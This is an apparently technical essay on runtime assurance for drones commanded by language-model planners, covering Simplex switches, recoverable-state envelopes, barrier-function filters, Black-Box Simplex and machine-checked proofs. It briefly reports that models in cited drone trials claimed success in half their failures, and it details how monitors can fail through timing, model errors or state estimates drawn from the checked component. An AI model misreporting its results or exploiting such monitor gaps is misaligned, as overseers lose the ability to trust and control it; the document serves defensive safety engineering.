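# Runtime assurance for language-model planners: bounding an untrusted planner with verified controllers

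## What runtime assurance is and where a language-model planner fits

Runtime assurance keeps a system safe in operation by checking an unproven component and overriding it when necessary. Engineers use it in aircraft, spacecraft, cars and walking robots, usually because the best-performing component is too complicated to verify, meaning that they cannot show by proof or thorough analysis that it meets its requirements. A recent example of such a component is the language-model planner, a large language model that turns a plain-language order ("watch the road north of the river until noon") into a sequence of high-level commands for an uncrewed vehicle, such as take off, fly to this point, circle and come home. Nobody can prove that those commands will be safe or right, so safety has to depend on simpler parts beneath the planner that engineers can check.

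The unproven component can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system, on the jets since late 2014, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial, opens with this rescue. The system worked without any model of what the pilot was doing or why, and the tutorial treats this independence as a defining feature of runtime assurance. Engineers who have verified the mechanism do not have to verify it again when the component above it changes, which is useful if that component is a language model that its provider keeps replacing. The tutorial also cautions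 that runtime assurance should raise confidence in a system and does not justify putting a hopeless component in charge.

Verifying the planner itself is harder than verifying a small neural network. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have verified smaller networks, including a learned controller for emergency braking. Large general-purpose models are harder to verify because their output is random and open-ended, and because the properties that matter depend on how the model interacts with sensing, planning and a physical machine. Correct behavior is also harder to specify for a planner, because nobody has a formula for understanding an order, while a braking controller's requirement to stop before the obstacle is easy to write down.

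Testing does not close the gap either. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had language models fly small drones, mostly in simulation, and used flight records to score 1,037 trials. Of these, 124 failed, some because of defects in the researchers' own server, and in half of the failures the model reported success. In commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" means about one event in a billion flight hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a failed mission is far less serious than a crash, but no plausible amount of test flying would close the gap between them.

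### A surveillance drone and its three layers

Suppose a small multirotor drone has orders to watch sector A for twenty minutes in total. Sector A is 2 km north of the launch point. The launch point is at the centre of a square geofence, a boundary 6 km on a side that the drone may not cross. During the flight, the commander may send the drone to sector B, 2 km east of the launch point. Giving a vehicle a new objective, area or target during a mission is called retasking. Zone R, west of sector A, is closed until the commander authorizes entry. The drone cruises at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its battery lasts thirty minutes in the air, with the last three kept as a reserve. These figures are invented but realistic.

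Software for such a vehicle is divided into layers that run at different speeds. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes how robotics arrived at this design. Earlier robots sensed, planned, and then executed the plan like a computer program. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and if one step had an unexpected outcome, the robot continued with steps that no longer fit the situation. At least three groups independently developed similar solutions, and Gat thinks the number of layers follows from what each has to store. The autopilot, at the bottom, ties sensor readings to motor commands and stores almost nothing. The executive layer orders the steps of a task and checks that each has finished, so it needs a record of the past. The planner uses predictions about the future, and it can be slow because the other layers keep running while it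 works.

A language-model planner is much slower than an autopilot. An autopilot nests its control loops. The *Controller Diagrams* for PX4, an open-source autopilot, show, for example, an outer loop that holds position and another that controls how fast the aircraft rotates. Ramos Silva and Burke put the autopilot's control rate at hundreds of cycles a second. For a language model they measured a median of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per turn, depending on the model, with no upper limit. At cruising speed the surveillance drone covers 9 to 47 metres in that time, and it needs 22.5 metres to stop. The planner therefore cannot be the part that stops the drone at the fence, however good its decisions are.

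What should do the work of the executive layer is less obvious. When the models in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials flew a mission command by command, they did that work themselves and failed at it more often than at anything else. Asked to hold position for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials, and in 53 they moved on before eight seconds had passed. A language model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another function call. Ordinary code can keep time, which is a good reason to use it for that task.

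Emami, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted UAV Operations and Communications*, also place the model at the top, as a "meta-controller" that handles goals and constraints and leaves flight control to the layers below. They cite an earlier survey with feedback from 52 practitioners, whose concerns about safety, performance and cost suggested that language models suit advice and support better than direct control. A planner whose every command must pass a check has a role somewhere between advice and direct control.

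### From safe upgrades to learned components

The best-established design for runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to install new software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes industrial and defense systems that kept outdated controllers because a faulty upgrade could be ruinous. The usual protection, running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not solve this problem. If engineers upgraded only a minority of the copies, the old ones outvoted them, and if they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new version made the whole system fail.

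Sha and colleagues instead let two different controllers run side by side. Their outputs can differ as long as each controller keeps the machine within stated limits, and the system monitors the machine to check that the new controller does. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted whatever bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) then applied the design to a vapor-deposition process used to make semiconductors.

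In 2001 Sha restated the idea more generally, under the title *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses the example of sorting a list. Engineers have a slow sorting program that they have verified and a fast one that they cannot verify. They allow the fast program to rearrange the items but not to add, change or delete any, they check that its output is in order, and they set a timer. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the answer is always correct.

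Sorting is an easy case because a simple test shows whether the answer is right. Sha concedes that control often has no such test. When engineers cannot tell whether a command is correct, they can at most check whether the simple controller could still handle the resulting state. If it could, "we give it the benefit of doubt". This does little harm with a pendulum, because an odd but harmless push is soon corrected. But when a planner chooses which sector to watch, many of its possible mistakes would pass this check.

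Aviation already used a similar arrangement. Sha's paper describes an autopilot with the highest level of software certification that takes its steering commands from a guidance system certified two levels lower, because the guidance system is too complex to certify higher. Later systems put learned components in the same role. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information back to the complex one to avoid needless takeovers, and Perception Simplex, which applies the idea to sensing. *GURU* (2026) traces the pattern through flight control and spacecraft, then applies it across a whole hierarchy, with learned agents above, validated algorithms below and a rules engine between them. Zheng and colleagues apply it to foundation models, which include language models, and describe it as separating capability from authority. The model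 may propose any action, but it can move the vehicle only while the monitored conditions hold.

Simplex originally guaranteed a minimum level of performance as well as safety, because the backup could do the same job as the component it replaced. The slow sorting program still sorts, though it takes longer, and an old pendulum controller still balances the pendulum. Nothing simple and verified can do a language-model planner's job, so only the safety guarantee remains. When the surveillance drone's planner fails, the drone can stay safe by hovering or flying home, but nobody is then watching sector A.

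### Monitor, backup controller and envelope

The monitor, also called the decision module, determines whether a command or state is acceptable. It has to be simple enough to check. The backup controller, which is also simple and is verified in advance, takes over when the monitor rejects the planner's command. For the drone, it might brake and hover. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup might fly a safe circle. Some designs use a safety filter instead of a full takeover, changing an unsafe command only as much as safety requires. Sha insists that in every case, faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one, and the simple one must run on time.

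The envelope is the set of states and commands that the monitor allows. It has to be smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Take the drone 20 metres inside the geofence, flying straight at it at 15 metres per second. It has crossed no boundary, but it needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it is going to. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. What the envelope must contain is recoverable states, from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on. For a drone at distance *d* from the fence, approaching at speed *v* with braking *a*, that means

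*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

if one ignores delay and wind. At 15 metres per second the envelope ends 22.5 metres short of the fence, and at 5 metres per second it ends 2.5 metres short. The switching rule, which fixes when the backup controller takes over, has to add a margin for everything the formula leaves out.

The properties described so far concern platform safety, which means that the vehicle does not crash, leave its permitted space or exceed its physical limits. Mission feasibility is a separate property, which means that the vehicle can still meet the mission's stated requirements after it carries out a command. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) defines both for a car. In that paper, platform safety requires minimum values for the distance to other objects, the time to collision and the margin to the edge of the road. The mission consists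 of required checkpoints, a goal, restricted regions and a remaining fuel budget. The monitor predicts a fixed number of steps ahead and accepts a command only if the car stays safe and the mission stays achievable at every step.

In the drone example, a safe action can still prevent the drone from completing its task. Flying to sector A takes 133 seconds, the watch takes 1,200, and the flight home takes another 133. With the reserve set aside, that leaves about two and a half minutes to spare. A trip from sector A to sector B and back takes a little over six minutes. The trip would be safe, because the drone could cut the watch short and get home with its reserve intact, but it could no longer complete the full twenty-minute watch.

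### Five kinds of planner error

For someone building the checks, it is useful to group a planner's errors by which part of the system could catch them. One such part is a command gate, which is software between the planner and the autopilot that accepts or refuses each command by fixed rules. Another is a program that checks commands against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time, such as "never enter zone R before authorization".

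| Error | Example with the surveillance drone | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed command | A waypoint with no altitude, or a function that does not exist | The command gate, on reading it |
| Physically unsafe command | A waypoint beyond the geofence, or a descent too fast to arrest | A safety filter, or the monitor and backup controller |
| Breach of a written rule | Entry into zone R before authorization | A checker that holds the rules in temporal logic |
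| Command that makes the mission infeasible | A trip to sector B and back during the watch | A mission-level monitor that forecasts time and battery |
| Valid but wrong command | A move to sector B when the commander meant the eastern edge of sector A | No fixed check; possibly a person who confirms the change |

Some commands fit more than one row, and it is simplest to count each under the first check it fails. The boundaries between rows are partly a matter of choice. For instance, Tsai and Hariri treat restricted regions as part of mission feasibility, but a rule about zone R can be checked without forecasting the battery, so it makes sense to check it separately.

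Checks further down the table require more information. The monitor can check a command's format from the command alone. To check physical safety, it also needs the vehicle's state and a model of how the vehicle moves, and to check the zone R rule, it needs a record of whether authorization has arrived. To judge feasibility, it needs the mission's requirements and a forecast. For the last row, it would need information about what the commander wanted, which the planner was supposed to work out.

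Retasking makes this worse because it changes the standard that the feasibility check applies. Five minutes into the watch, a round trip to sector B fails that check. But suppose the planner misreads a message and records sector B as the new objective, with ten minutes of watching required. The drone can now fly to sector B, stay for up to fourteen minutes, and return with its reserve untouched. The flight passes every check, including the one that much the same flight would have failed a moment earlier. Because the monitor checks each new command afresh, a long run of planner errors can't carry the drone over the fence, but the drone's actions can still move further and further from what the commander wanted.

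This directly affects control over the use of force. An armed drone can fly safely to the wrong sector, and an unarmed drone can safely follow the wrong truck while sending pictures to someone who is choosing targets. A commander who is accountable for an attack needs to know that the drone is watching the place and people the commander chose, and a verified backup controller provides no evidence of that.

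## Building the switch to a verified backup controller

A verified backup controller can keep the drone inside its geofence however badly the planner performs, and the proof is short enough to give in full. The proof depends on the set of recoverable states, so anyone building the switch has to work out that set first.

### Recoverable states and the induction argument

A state is allowed if it breaks no safety rule at that moment. For the surveillance drone, that means any position inside the fence, at any speed. The recoverable states are a smaller set, and its size depends on the backup controller. A controller that brakes harder can recover from more states. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve within the vehicle's physical limits. A simple backup controller usually covers only part of it.

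Engineers can sometimes derive a formula for the recoverable states in advance, such as the braking rule *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, so the monitor only has to plug in the current values. For a complicated vehicle, such formulas are hard to find and tend to exclude many recoverable states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup controller during the flight and check whether any simulated state breaks a rule. Because the simulation covers a limited time, it must end in a condition that the vehicle can safely hold forever, such as a hover. Hobbs and colleagues warn that noise and modeling errors can distort the prediction more as the simulated maneuver gets longer.

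Several times a second, the monitor predicts the state the vehicle will be in at the next check if it keeps following the planner's command. If that state is recoverable, the command stands. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. A single command can last for many checks. At ten checks a second, the monitor runs about 1,330 times during the order to fly to sector A.

Suppose the drone is in a recoverable state. If the command passes the check, the next state is also recoverable, because that is what the monitor tested. If the command fails, the backup controller takes over from a recoverable state, so it can keep the drone in allowed states from then on. Each of those states is recoverable too, since the backup controller could continue from it. The next state is therefore recoverable in both cases. Since the drone starts its mission in a recoverable state, hovering above the launch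 point, every later state of the flight is recoverable. Every recoverable state is an allowed state, so the drone never crosses the fence.

This argument holds whatever the planner's error rate. If the planner issues a thousand bad commands in a row, the check rejects each one, and the last is no more dangerous than the first because every check starts from the drone's actual state, not the planner's estimate of it. The envelope can therefore keep the drone from crossing the fence however many errors accumulate. The same argument works for any property that engineers can write as a set of allowed states, which includes not crossing the fence but excludes doing what the commander wanted.

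The monitor has to test the next state, because a system that can recover now could, in principle, be carried beyond recovery by one bad command before the next check. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) balanced an inverted pendulum with a neural network and switched to a simple controller whenever the pendulum left a region from which that controller could recover. Their monitor tested only the current state, and they acknowledge the risk. They left out the prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the region was much smaller than the true one, and they never saw such a failure in their experiments. This was a reasonable choice for a pendulum on a bench, but without the prediction the induction argument does not strictly apply.

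### What the proof takes for granted

The argument assumes that the monitor has the correct state of the vehicle. If the position estimate is wrong, an unrecoverable state can look recoverable. The monitor therefore should not rely on information from the component it is checking. This mistake is easy to make because the unproven path, all of which Zheng and colleagues call the "controller", can include perception and the construction of a world model as well as planning. In a second experiment, Nesti and colleagues separated the monitor and safe controller from the neural network driving their rover. The network could use a camera, but the monitor and safe controller used only a laser scanner, and they ran in a separate virtual machine so that an attack on the network's software could not reach them.

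The monitor also needs an accurate model of how the vehicle moves. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested what happens when the model leaves something out. Their wheeled delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while its main controller was made to steer the wrong way at intervals. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one step of 0.05 seconds ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the real robot, where wheels slip and motors respond late, the robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 metres with the same one-step check. With ten steps it still broke the 1-metre limit three times, and with fifteen it stayed within 0.69 metres in every test. The team found the fifteen-step setting by trial and error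 on the hardware, and the proof covers only the simplified robot.

The switch also relies on assumptions about timing. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework that generates the monitor automatically once an engineer has supplied two controllers and the conditions for switching between them. The monitor runs at a fixed interval Δ and switches to the backup controller if any possible command could take the robot out of its safe set within 2Δ. The check covers two intervals because one may pass before the monitor runs again and another before the backup controller runs. Because the check covers every possible command, the monitor needs no information about the planner.

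Desai and colleagues proved that this rule keeps the robot safe if, among other things, both controllers run at least once every Δ. They then simulated a drone patrolling a city for 104 hours, over about 1,500 km. On 109 occasions, the backup controller took over and averted a possible failure. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In each crash, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the operating system had not run the backup controller soon enough. The researchers believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they left that for later work. The crashes don't contradict the proof, because the simulation broke its timing condition, but they show that a builder should treat the scheduling of the backup controller as part of the safety case.

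The backup controller has to work from every state that the monitor classifies as recoverable, and it needs working hardware. If a motor fails, neither the planner's controller nor the backup may be able to fly the drone. The switch also can't protect the drone if the planner can send commands to the motors without going through it.

### How far from the fence the switch must act

For the surveillance drone, engineers can convert most of these assumptions into metres. The earlier stopping distance of 22.5 metres assumed braking at 5 metres per second squared. Suppose that the engineers can verify only 3 for the backup controller, because it must also cope with a tailwind and a heavy camera. If the drone flies straight at the fence at speed *v*, the switch must act at a distance of at least

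*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *e*

where *a* is the braking, *t*₁ the time between checks, *t*₂ the delay before the motors respond, and *e* the largest error in the position estimate.

| What uses up distance | Value | Metres at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Braking to a stop | 3 m/s² | 37.5 |
| Time between checks | 0.1 s | 1.5 |
| Delay before braking begins | 0.2 s | 3 |
| Position error | 3 m | 3 |
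| **Total** | | **45** |

The autopilot enforces the speed cap, so 15 metres per second is the worst case whatever the planner commands. Without the cap, the planner could accelerate the drone between checks, and the drone would then travel farther during the delay and take longer to stop.

If the switch had to wait for the language model to order the stop, a turn of 3.1 seconds, the slowest median in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials, would add 46.5 metres, for a total of 91.5 metres. Even that margin would not be enough, because a turn has no upper time limit.

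Most of the 45 metres comes from a term that grows with the square of the speed. At 5 metres per second, the same formula gives only 8.7 metres. A monitor that recalculates the distance from the drone's current speed towards the fence will therefore interfere much less than one that closes off a fixed strip. A fixed 45-metre strip removes only 3 percent of the area of a geofence 6 km across, but it would leave the drone no room to fly between two rows of buildings 80 metres apart.

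### Handing control back

The safety proof holds even if the planner never regains control. But a drone that stays under its backup controller will hover by the fence until its battery runs low, so most designs include a way to return control to the planner.

Returning control as soon as the planner's command passes the check again can cause rapid switching between controllers. At the 45-metre line, the backup controller slows the drone slightly, the check passes, the planner's command speeds it up, and the check fails, perhaps several times a second. Engineers call this chatter, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that it can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment on board. The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the planner than for taking it away. Nesti and colleagues gave their pendulum an instability score, from 0 when perfectly balanced to 1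 at the edge of the region they trusted. The safe controller took over at 1 and kept control until the score fell below 0.1.

SOTER builds a similar gap into its conditions. It returns control to the main controller only in a smaller set of states, from which no command could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ, so the main controller always keeps control for a while after getting it back. The backup controller must also be able to reach that smaller set in a finite time. In one test, a drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly between four points with its fast, unsafe controller, 24 seconds with the safe one, and 14 seconds when the monitor switched between them. If control could not return to the main controller, the first takeover would have left the slower one in charge for the rest of the flight. In the 104 hours of simulation, the main controllers were in charge more than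 96 percent of the time.

Some systems instead wait for an event before returning control. The F-16's ground-collision system holds its recovery maneuver until the aircraft is on a clear course. After an emergency stop, Nesti and colleagues' rover waits for a person to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again.

A language-model planner can also cause slower switching between controllers that a stricter threshold does not prevent. If the planner's latest order is still a waypoint beyond the fence, the backup controller brakes, backs the drone away, and returns control to the planner, which sends the drone toward the fence again. This could repeat safely every minute until the battery runs down. To stop it, the switch should discard the rejected order and keep the drone hovering until the planner issues a different one that passes.

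Designers also have to decide which backup controller takes priority when there are several. Desai and colleagues' drone had one monitor for collisions and another for the battery. The battery monitor triggered a landing if, after 2Δ more of the highest possible power use, the remaining charge might not be enough to land from the drone's maximum height. It returned control only above 85 percent charge, which in practice means after recharging. SOTER's guarantee covers several monitors at once only if no two control the same output, and the paper leaves coordinated switching for future work. On the surveillance drone, the fence backup would hover and the battery backup would land. Both act through the same motors, so the designers have to define which takes priority and verify the combination.

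### Envelopes that are too cautious

Every margin in the calculation makes the drone safer but also increases false rejections, in which the monitor refuses an acceptable command. The developers of the F-16 system treated unnecessary interventions as a serious problem. Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots could turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. To find out how long the system could wait before intervening, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They used these flights to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time than that remaining does not count as a nuisance.

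Operators might turn the monitor off if needless stops irritate them. More directly, a few such stops could keep the surveillance drone from finishing its watch, because it has about two and a half minutes to spare in the whole mission.

Engineers can reduce false rejections by accepting less protection where they judge the risk to be low. Nesti and colleagues used small safety zones at the sides of their rover because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have stopped it constantly. Engineers can also improve the backup. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot two verified backup controllers, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one that recovered sooner. The monitor accepted a command if either could recover from the result. In simulation, having both backups let the main controller drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before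 the switch acted, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with only one. On the real robot, though, all three violations at ten steps occurred with the two-controller version. The gain was small, and each extra controller adds another handover that can go wrong.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the backup plan in flight

Verifying a backup controller in advance is often the hardest part of the work. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this step in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their backup controller can be a neural network or any other program, and it can be wrong, because the monitor relies on a specific sequence of commands that it has already checked.

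At each step, the main controller proposes one command. The backup controller then writes a plan that starts with that command and continues to safety. For the surveillance drone, the plan might be to fly towards sector A for one more step, then brake, then hover. The monitor simulates the whole plan. It accepts the plan only if the drone stays safe throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever. If the monitor accepts the plan, it stores the plan and the drone carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or if the simulation takes too long, the drone follows the stored plan from the previous step.

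The induction argument still works with a stored plan in place of a verified controller. The drone starts with a plan that is safe to follow from its current state. The monitor replaces that plan only with another safe one, and once the drone executes the first command of a safe plan, the remaining commands are a safe plan from the new state. So the drone always has a safe plan to follow, whatever either controller produces.

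Mehmood and colleagues note that a monitor could achieve safety by rejecting every command, so they prove a second theorem, about what they call transparency. The main controller's commands always go through unchanged if they are all recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. The theorem helps diagnose the rejection of a recoverable command, because either the backup controller failed to find a safe continuation or the monitor failed to confirm one.

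Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s. The aircraft started around a circle up to 90,000 feet across and all flew towards the far side, so their direct paths crossed in the middle. The backup controller used neural networks that compress the rules of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu covers encounters between two aircraft. With three, the networks on their own let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept the three aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the minimum separation was 1,500.5 feet.

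In the test with four aircraft, Black-Box Simplex reduced needless intervention. The networks were safe on their own, but they kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart and pushed them far off course. With Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft came within 1,600 feet of each other and stayed much closer to the straight lines that the main controller had ordered.

The drawback is the computing time needed during the flight. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If the computer simulates fifteen aircraft one after another, looking 30 seconds ahead takes about eight seconds, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. If a check finishes late, the aircraft stay safe by following the stored plan, but they stop making progress on the mission. Jäger and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to do the heavy analysis before the flight. Verifying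 one backup controller took them about 100 minutes on a laptop. Each decision on the robot then took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond cycle.

For one small drone, simulating a plan to brake and hover takes little compute. Black-Box Simplex becomes more attractive when the way to safety is complicated, such as a route home that avoids zone R and several masts. Engineers would struggle to verify a route planner for every possible map, but the monitor has to check only the proposed route. The monitor still needs an accurate model of the vehicle. The F-16 simulations used the same model for the check and the flight, so they couldn't show the effects of model errors. Jäger and colleagues' results on the real robot suggest how large those effects can be.

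### NASA's machine-checked framework

A proof on paper can contain mistakes, especially a proof about switching, which has many cases. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, write the argument in PVS, a theorem prover that checks every step by computer. They use an extension called Plaidypvs to reason about systems that combine discrete decisions, such as a switch, with continuous motion. The extension also lets them leave the untrusted controller undefined, so the proof holds for any controller that stays within stated limits, such as a maximum speed.

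Their general rule reduces the safety of the whole system to three smaller statements. *M* is the condition the monitor checks, and *G* is a condition that must hold whenever the backup controller takes over.

1. At the start, the vehicle is safe and either *M* or *G* holds.
2. If the untrusted controller starts from a safe state and never runs for longer than a time τ without a check, the vehicle stays safe, and *G* holds whenever *M* fails.
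3. If the backup controller starts where *G* holds, the vehicle stays safe for as long as that controller runs.

If control can return to the planner, engineers have to prove a fourth statement, which ensures that *M* holds whenever control returns. This is the same induction argument as before, with the timing assumption now explicit in τ. For each new vehicle, engineers fill in the conditions and prove the smaller statements, and the overall result then follows from the general rule.

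In one example, a drone follows another and has to keep its distance. While working through the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that it needed an upper limit on τ. The limit depends on the range of speeds and on how hard the follower can brake. Tests could easily have missed it, because a slightly slow monitor would fail only when a check came at the worst possible moment.

In a geofence for a fixed-wing aircraft, the untrusted controller may fly anywhere inside an inner circle. In a warning ring around that circle, the backup controller turns the aircraft until it faces the centre and then flies straight there. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft covers between position checks plus twice its turning radius. An aircraft that flies at 25 metres per second, turns with a radius of 100 metres and checks its position every 0.2 seconds needs a ring 205 metres wide,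 before any allowance for position error, compared with 45 metres for the multirotor. The inner circle must also be large enough to keep the centre outside the aircraft's turning circle. Otherwise, the aircraft could keep turning without ever facing the centre.

These proofs concern mathematical models of aircraft. The geofence example ignores height, and its turn equations omit wind. Slagel and colleagues also say they do not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system. Their framework verifies the logic of the switch, but engineers still have to show that the flight software implements that logic and that the real aircraft turns as tightly as the model does.

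### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A switch replaces the planner's command entirely, even where a safety filter would need only a small correction. The filter uses a function *h* of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive where the vehicle is safe and negative where it is not. For the surveillance drone, take a line set back from the fence by the 7.5 metres that cover delay and position error, and let *h* be the distance left to that line. The filter then requires

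*h* ≥ 0 and d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. The second part is the control barrier condition. It lets *h* shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left, so the drone may approach the line quickly from far away and must approach ever more slowly as it gets close. At the line itself, *h* cannot shrink at all. If the condition always holds, *h* never falls below its starting value times *e*^(−α*t*), so it never becomes negative. When the vehicle can satisfy the condition from every safe state, *h* is a control barrier function.

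At each step, the filter solves a small optimization problem. Among all the commands that the vehicle can carry out and that satisfy the condition, it chooses the *u* that minimizes

|*u* − *u*ₚ|²

where *u*ₚ is the command that would carry out the planner's order. If *u*ₚ already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

For the drone, d*h*/d*t* is minus its speed towards the line, so the condition limits that speed to α*h*. With α set at 0.2 per second, the drone may approach at 15 metres per second when it is 75 metres away, at 8 when it is 40 metres away and at 2 when it is 10 metres away. Keeping to this limit requires a deceleration of α times the speed, which the drone can manage because it never exceeds 3 metres per second squared. A larger α would let the drone fly closer at full speed but would require more braking than the engineers have verified. The switch starts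 braking 37.5 metres from the same line, so this filter intervenes twice as far out, though more gently. Engineers can reduce this difference by building the braking formula into *h*, as Hobbs and colleagues do in one example, and the drone then brakes harder near the line.

The smallest change to a command is not always the most sensible one. Suppose the planner orders the drone to a waypoint to the north-east, beyond the fence. The filter removes only the part of the motion that would cross the fence, so the drone slides east along the fence to the point nearest the waypoint. The drone stays safe but goes somewhere nobody ordered it to go. A switch would stop the drone instead, which would make the planner's mistake much easier for an operator to notice.

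Researchers disagree about whether filters chatter. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate chatter but require more computing. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a weakness of filters, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. They can both be right, because the filtered command changes smoothly with the true state, but a drone acts on an estimate of its state, which can jump.

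A more serious problem is that the optimization may have no solution. If a gust leaves the drone too fast and too close, no command within its limits satisfies the condition, so the filter cannot supply one. The computer can solve the problem quickly and predictably for vehicles whose equations suit the method, but Jäger and colleagues note that it is hard to guarantee an answer in time for others. Finding a valid *h* for a vehicle with limited thrust is also difficult. Mehmood and colleagues make a related case for their own design, because its stored plan remains available when the optimization fails. A third option, blending the two controllers' outputs in changing proportions, avoids abrupt switches but is harder to verify because the controllers can work against each other.

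For a drone controlled by a language-model planner, the strongest arrangement is probably a filter combined with a switch to the verified backup controller. The filter can handle routine cases, such as a waypoint slightly too close to the fence, without interrupting the mission. The system switches to the backup controller when the filter has no solution, when the planner stops responding, or when the filter would have to change a command so much that it no longer resembles the original.

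### Turning a vague command into a set of motions

A filter works on numbers, but a language model may produce a phrase such as "evade to the left", which covers many motions. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this in *SAGE-LLM*, using a simulated pursuit in which one drone has to catch another without hitting obstacles. They assign to each phrase available to the model a main direction and an angle of uncertainty, which together form a cone of directions. The angle might be 10 degrees for precise tracking and 60 degrees for an emergency evasion.

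The program then predicts where each direction in the cone would take the drone and measures the distance to the surface of the nearest obstacle. It takes the smallest of these distances and subtracts a safety margin. If the result is negative, at least one reading of the phrase is unsafe, and the program treats the command as hazardous. A vague command therefore needs more clear space than a precise one. If the surveillance drone moves 100 metres, it can end up about 17 metres to either side of its intended line with an uncertainty of 10 degrees, and 87 metres with an uncertainty of 60 degrees. A planner that gives vague commands will have more of them refused, which seems appropriate.

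Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. In the main comparison, where the drone could also retrieve stored knowledge about tactics, the safety check raised the share of episodes without any danger violation from 45 to 85 percent and the share of successful pursuits from 70 to 80 percent. With retrieval off, the check raised danger-free episodes from 60 to 90 percent. These percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests that there may have been as few as twenty episodes per setting, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

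The check clearly helps, but Zhao and colleagues describe it as a provable safety certification, and the result would have been 100 percent if the guarantee's assumptions had held. Unlike the designs above, their system has no verified backup. When the check finds a command hazardous, control passes to a second controller that also uses a language model, so the induction argument fails in the situations where it matters most. Zhao and colleagues also state a barrier condition for a few basic directions and extend it to the whole cone by mixing the corresponding controls. But a mixed control affects the safety function of every direction at once, so the separate conditions do not guarantee the combined one without further assumptions. Engineers could keep the cone, which is a good way to make a vague command checkable, and put a verified controller behind it.

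In another set of simulated flights, a language model declared where the obstacles were and chose a quadrotor's maneuvers one at a time from a small, verified library. A model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short trajectory by optimization and flies the first part of it, steered around the obstacles. With this controller disabled, the drone flew straight toward the target position and hit an obstacle that the language model had correctly declared, so the safe motion had come from the controller. But the controller avoided only declared obstacles, and it treated avoidance as a strong preference rather than a strict limit. It could have flown the drone into a wall that the language model overlooked, so a drone built this way still needs a monitor with its own sensors.

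## Limiting the planner to behavior trees built from tested actions

The switch and the filter accept any command that leaves the drone recoverable, so the planner can still have the drone do almost anything inside the fence. Engineers can also restrict which commands the planner can issue, often by putting a behavior tree between it and the autopilot. A behavior tree is a tree of conditions and actions that a program re-evaluates many times a second to choose the robot's next action. Engineers write the actions as ordinary functions, such as "fly to this point" or "watch this sector for a set time", and test them before the flight. The planner can choose and arrange these actions but cannot alter them. The tree also handles timekeeping, which language models do badly.

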